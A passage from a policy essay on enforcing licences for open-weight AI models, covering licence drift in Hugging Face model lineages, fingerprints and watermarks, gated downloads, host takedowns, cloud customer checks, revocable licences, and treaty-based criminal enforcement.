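Retrained models are a more direct test, because whoever publishes one passes on the weights. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced family trees among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, linking each retrained model to its parent. One IBM model had 146 recorded descendants over several generations. Licences tended to change from restrictive or commercial to open-source down the tree, and models under the Llama 3 licence usually came before models under the Apache licence. Laufer and colleagues note that some of these changes depart from the parent's terms. *Towards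 Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) lists a RAIL parent with a non-RAIL descendant as one typical break in a model's licence history.

Many licence conflicts seem to result from carelessness, which is fairly easy to fix. Jewitt and colleagues wrote a program that suggests a licence compatible with everything a project uses, and it found one for 86.4% of the conflicts between models and projects. A hosting site could go further and refuse uploads whose licences drop the parent model's restrictions, since many uploaders already declare the parent. This check would miss uploaders who deliberately leave the parent out.

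### Tracking tools and fingerprints

McDuff and colleagues find tools for checking whether people obey a licence "severely lacking". Open-source projects rely on automatic code scanners, manual reviews and complaints from the public. A scanner can detect that a program uses a certain model, but it usually can't detect whether people are using the program to write novels or threats. McDuff and colleagues suggest better channels for public complaints, which seems the most useful of their ideas here because victims are often the first to know about misuse. A facility could run one complaints office for all its models without reading anyone's private messages.

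Fingerprints could help investigators trace a model. Before release, the developer trains the model to give set answers to a few strange, secret questions. If investigators later suspect that a chat service is using the model, they can ask it those questions. Suppose an unrelated model has a one in a hundred chance of giving the expected answer to each question. If the answers are independent, it would get five in a row right only once in ten billion tries. This works when outsiders can query the suspect's service. The company that threatened the journalist kept its copy private, so investigators would have only the messages.

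A developer can watermark a model's text by slightly biasing its choice of words, in a pattern that readers don't notice but a statistical test can detect. With open weights, however, the user often controls the program that picks the words and can leave the bias out. Retraining may also damage a fingerprint or watermark built into the weights, and the user has unlimited time to try.

Gated downloads would instead identify recipients, who would give their names and accept the terms before getting the file. The facility could also put a different fingerprint in each copy to trace leaks. Fourteen yes-or-no marks are enough to tell 16,384 copies apart. But two recipients could compare their files to find the differences, and after one leak everyone else can avoid the gate. A gated download that forbids sharing would also make it harder to treat the weights as published under American export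 law. Gating therefore suits vetted users better than the general public.

### Hosts and cloud providers

A hosting site can remove a model quickly without going to court. When copies of the first Llama appeared online in March 2023, Meta sent takedown notices under the American copyright law that protects websites if they remove infringing material. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the notices. Under that law, a website normally restores contested material within about two weeks unless the complainant sues, so to keep contested copies offline, Meta would have had to ask a court whether it owned the weights.

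Removal under the site's own rules avoids this problem, because a host can refuse to carry a model for any reason its terms allow. The *Getty* ruling may also give British courts more power over those who offer models there. According to Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the judge held that offering weights for download in Britain, and the downloads that followed, amounted to importing them. Still, removal mainly stops people who don't yet have a copy.

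Cloud providers are better placed to stop someone who has a copy, if the model is too big to run on a home computer. But a model with a trillion weights at 4 bits each fits in the memory of a single server with eight H100 chips, which costs about $16,000 a month to rent at the price used earlier. The user therefore needs a provider but looks to it like any other small customer. To spot the harassment, the provider would have to inspect what its customers were doing, and most honest customers would object.

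It would make more sense to require only that providers check who their customers are, keep the records for a set time, and hand them over when a court asks. In the invented example, if the chance of identifying the user rose from 50% to 90%, the expected penalty would rise from $225,000 to $405,000. The duty would not affect anyone using a small model at home.

### Licences that a developer can take back

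Ordinary open-source licences stay in force even if the developer regrets the release. Microsoft published its WizardLM 2 model under the Apache licence in 2024 and promptly deleted it because nobody had tested it for toxic output, but others had already copied and shared it. *On the Modification and Revocation of Open Source Licenses* (Gagnon, Benjamin and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to argue for licences that a developer can change or withdraw.

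The proposed "Modifiable" licence would let a developer force users onto a newer version, add forbidden uses, or end the licence. The developer would have to act in good faith to prevent harm or liability, treat all users in the same position alike, and allow a reasonable time to comply. Anyone who had passed the model on would have to forward the developer's notice to the recipients. In the proposal's example, a developer publishes a model that analyses body movements to prevent accidents at work, then learns that others are using it for mass surveillance by identifying people from their walk. The developer bans that use for everyone and gives users 30 days to stop.

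The proposal works best for something like a product recall. If a hospital's model turns out to give worse advice about women, the hospital will probably be glad to know and switch to a corrected version. The proposal does much less about deliberate misuse. If the facility ended the licence because of one company's threats, every hospital would have to stop using the model, while that company could ignore the notice as it had ignored the licence. Gagnon and colleagues accept that a withdrawal would be unlikely to reach every downstream user through licence files alone. Businesses might also avoid a model that they could lose in a month, and such terms would probably weaken a facility's promise to make its members independent of foreign suppliers.

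Under California's AI Transparency Act, a developer that licenses a covered system must require the licensee to keep the system able to mark its output as AI-generated. If the developer learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must end the licence within 96 hours, so enforcement depends on the developer finding out.

### Public law instead of private terms

Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses of AI to forbid. A criminal law binds people who never accepted a licence, and it applies whether or not anyone owns the weights. Police and prosecutors can also demand records from a cloud provider, which a developer can't do before it sues. San Francisco's city attorney took this approach in 2024, suing the operators of websites that used modified open models to produce sexual images of people without their consent. The developers of those models had not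 brought such a case.

Giving up on private terms has drawbacks. Legislation is slower, and in the United States the constitution protects some hateful or false speech that a licence could forbid. Henderson and Lemley accept that developers would have fewer tools against misuse. But they point out that private terms can be too broad, as when a blanket ban on medical use may stop people from getting help they need. They also expect companies to enforce their terms against competitors long before they enforce them against people who harm others. A public facility would have less reason to target competitors, though its members might be tempted to protect their national companies.

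Fraud, threats and malicious software are already crimes in most countries. But authorities often have no way to reach an offender in another country, and governments can do more about that than developers can.

### What a treaty could add

The members of an international facility could write the forbidden uses into their treaty and promise to make them crimes, a duty that a company can't impose on a government. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly requires each member to forbid anyone on its territory from carrying out the banned activities, and to apply the same criminal law to its own citizens abroad. The 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking also requires a state that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite them or submit the case to its prosecutors.

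Under these rules, the facility would send its evidence to the prosecutor in the user's country of residence, and nobody would need to argue about copyright. Members could agree in advance to preserve computer records at one another's request. They could also give the journalist, as the person harmed, a right to sue. The list of crimes would have to be short and exact, since no government should prosecute someone under a clause as loose as a ban on disparaging people. Members that disagree about satire or criticism of officials would probably agree only on the worst uses, such as attacks on hospitals or help with biological weapons.

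As a rough illustration using the invented figures, suppose a complaints office raises the chance of noticing misuse from 30% to 50%, and the treaty raises the chance of success in the legal steps from 30% to 80%. The chance of a penalty becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%, and the expected cost of misuse rises to $1 million. If the legal steps might have only a 5% chance of success against a user in a country outside the treaty, that user's expected cost is about $62,500. Some people would therefore operate from outside, as online fraudsters already do, so the treaty's value would depend heavily on which countries joined.

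The facility's members could also suspend a government's access to the next model if it refused to prosecute violators. That would hurt a state that depends on the facility more than a fine would. The threat is weaker when the government itself breaks the licence. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the treaty's investigators later found that its air force had kept using chemical weapons. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. A member state that used a published model for a forbidden military purpose might likewise lose its vote and its access to later models, but it would still have the weights.
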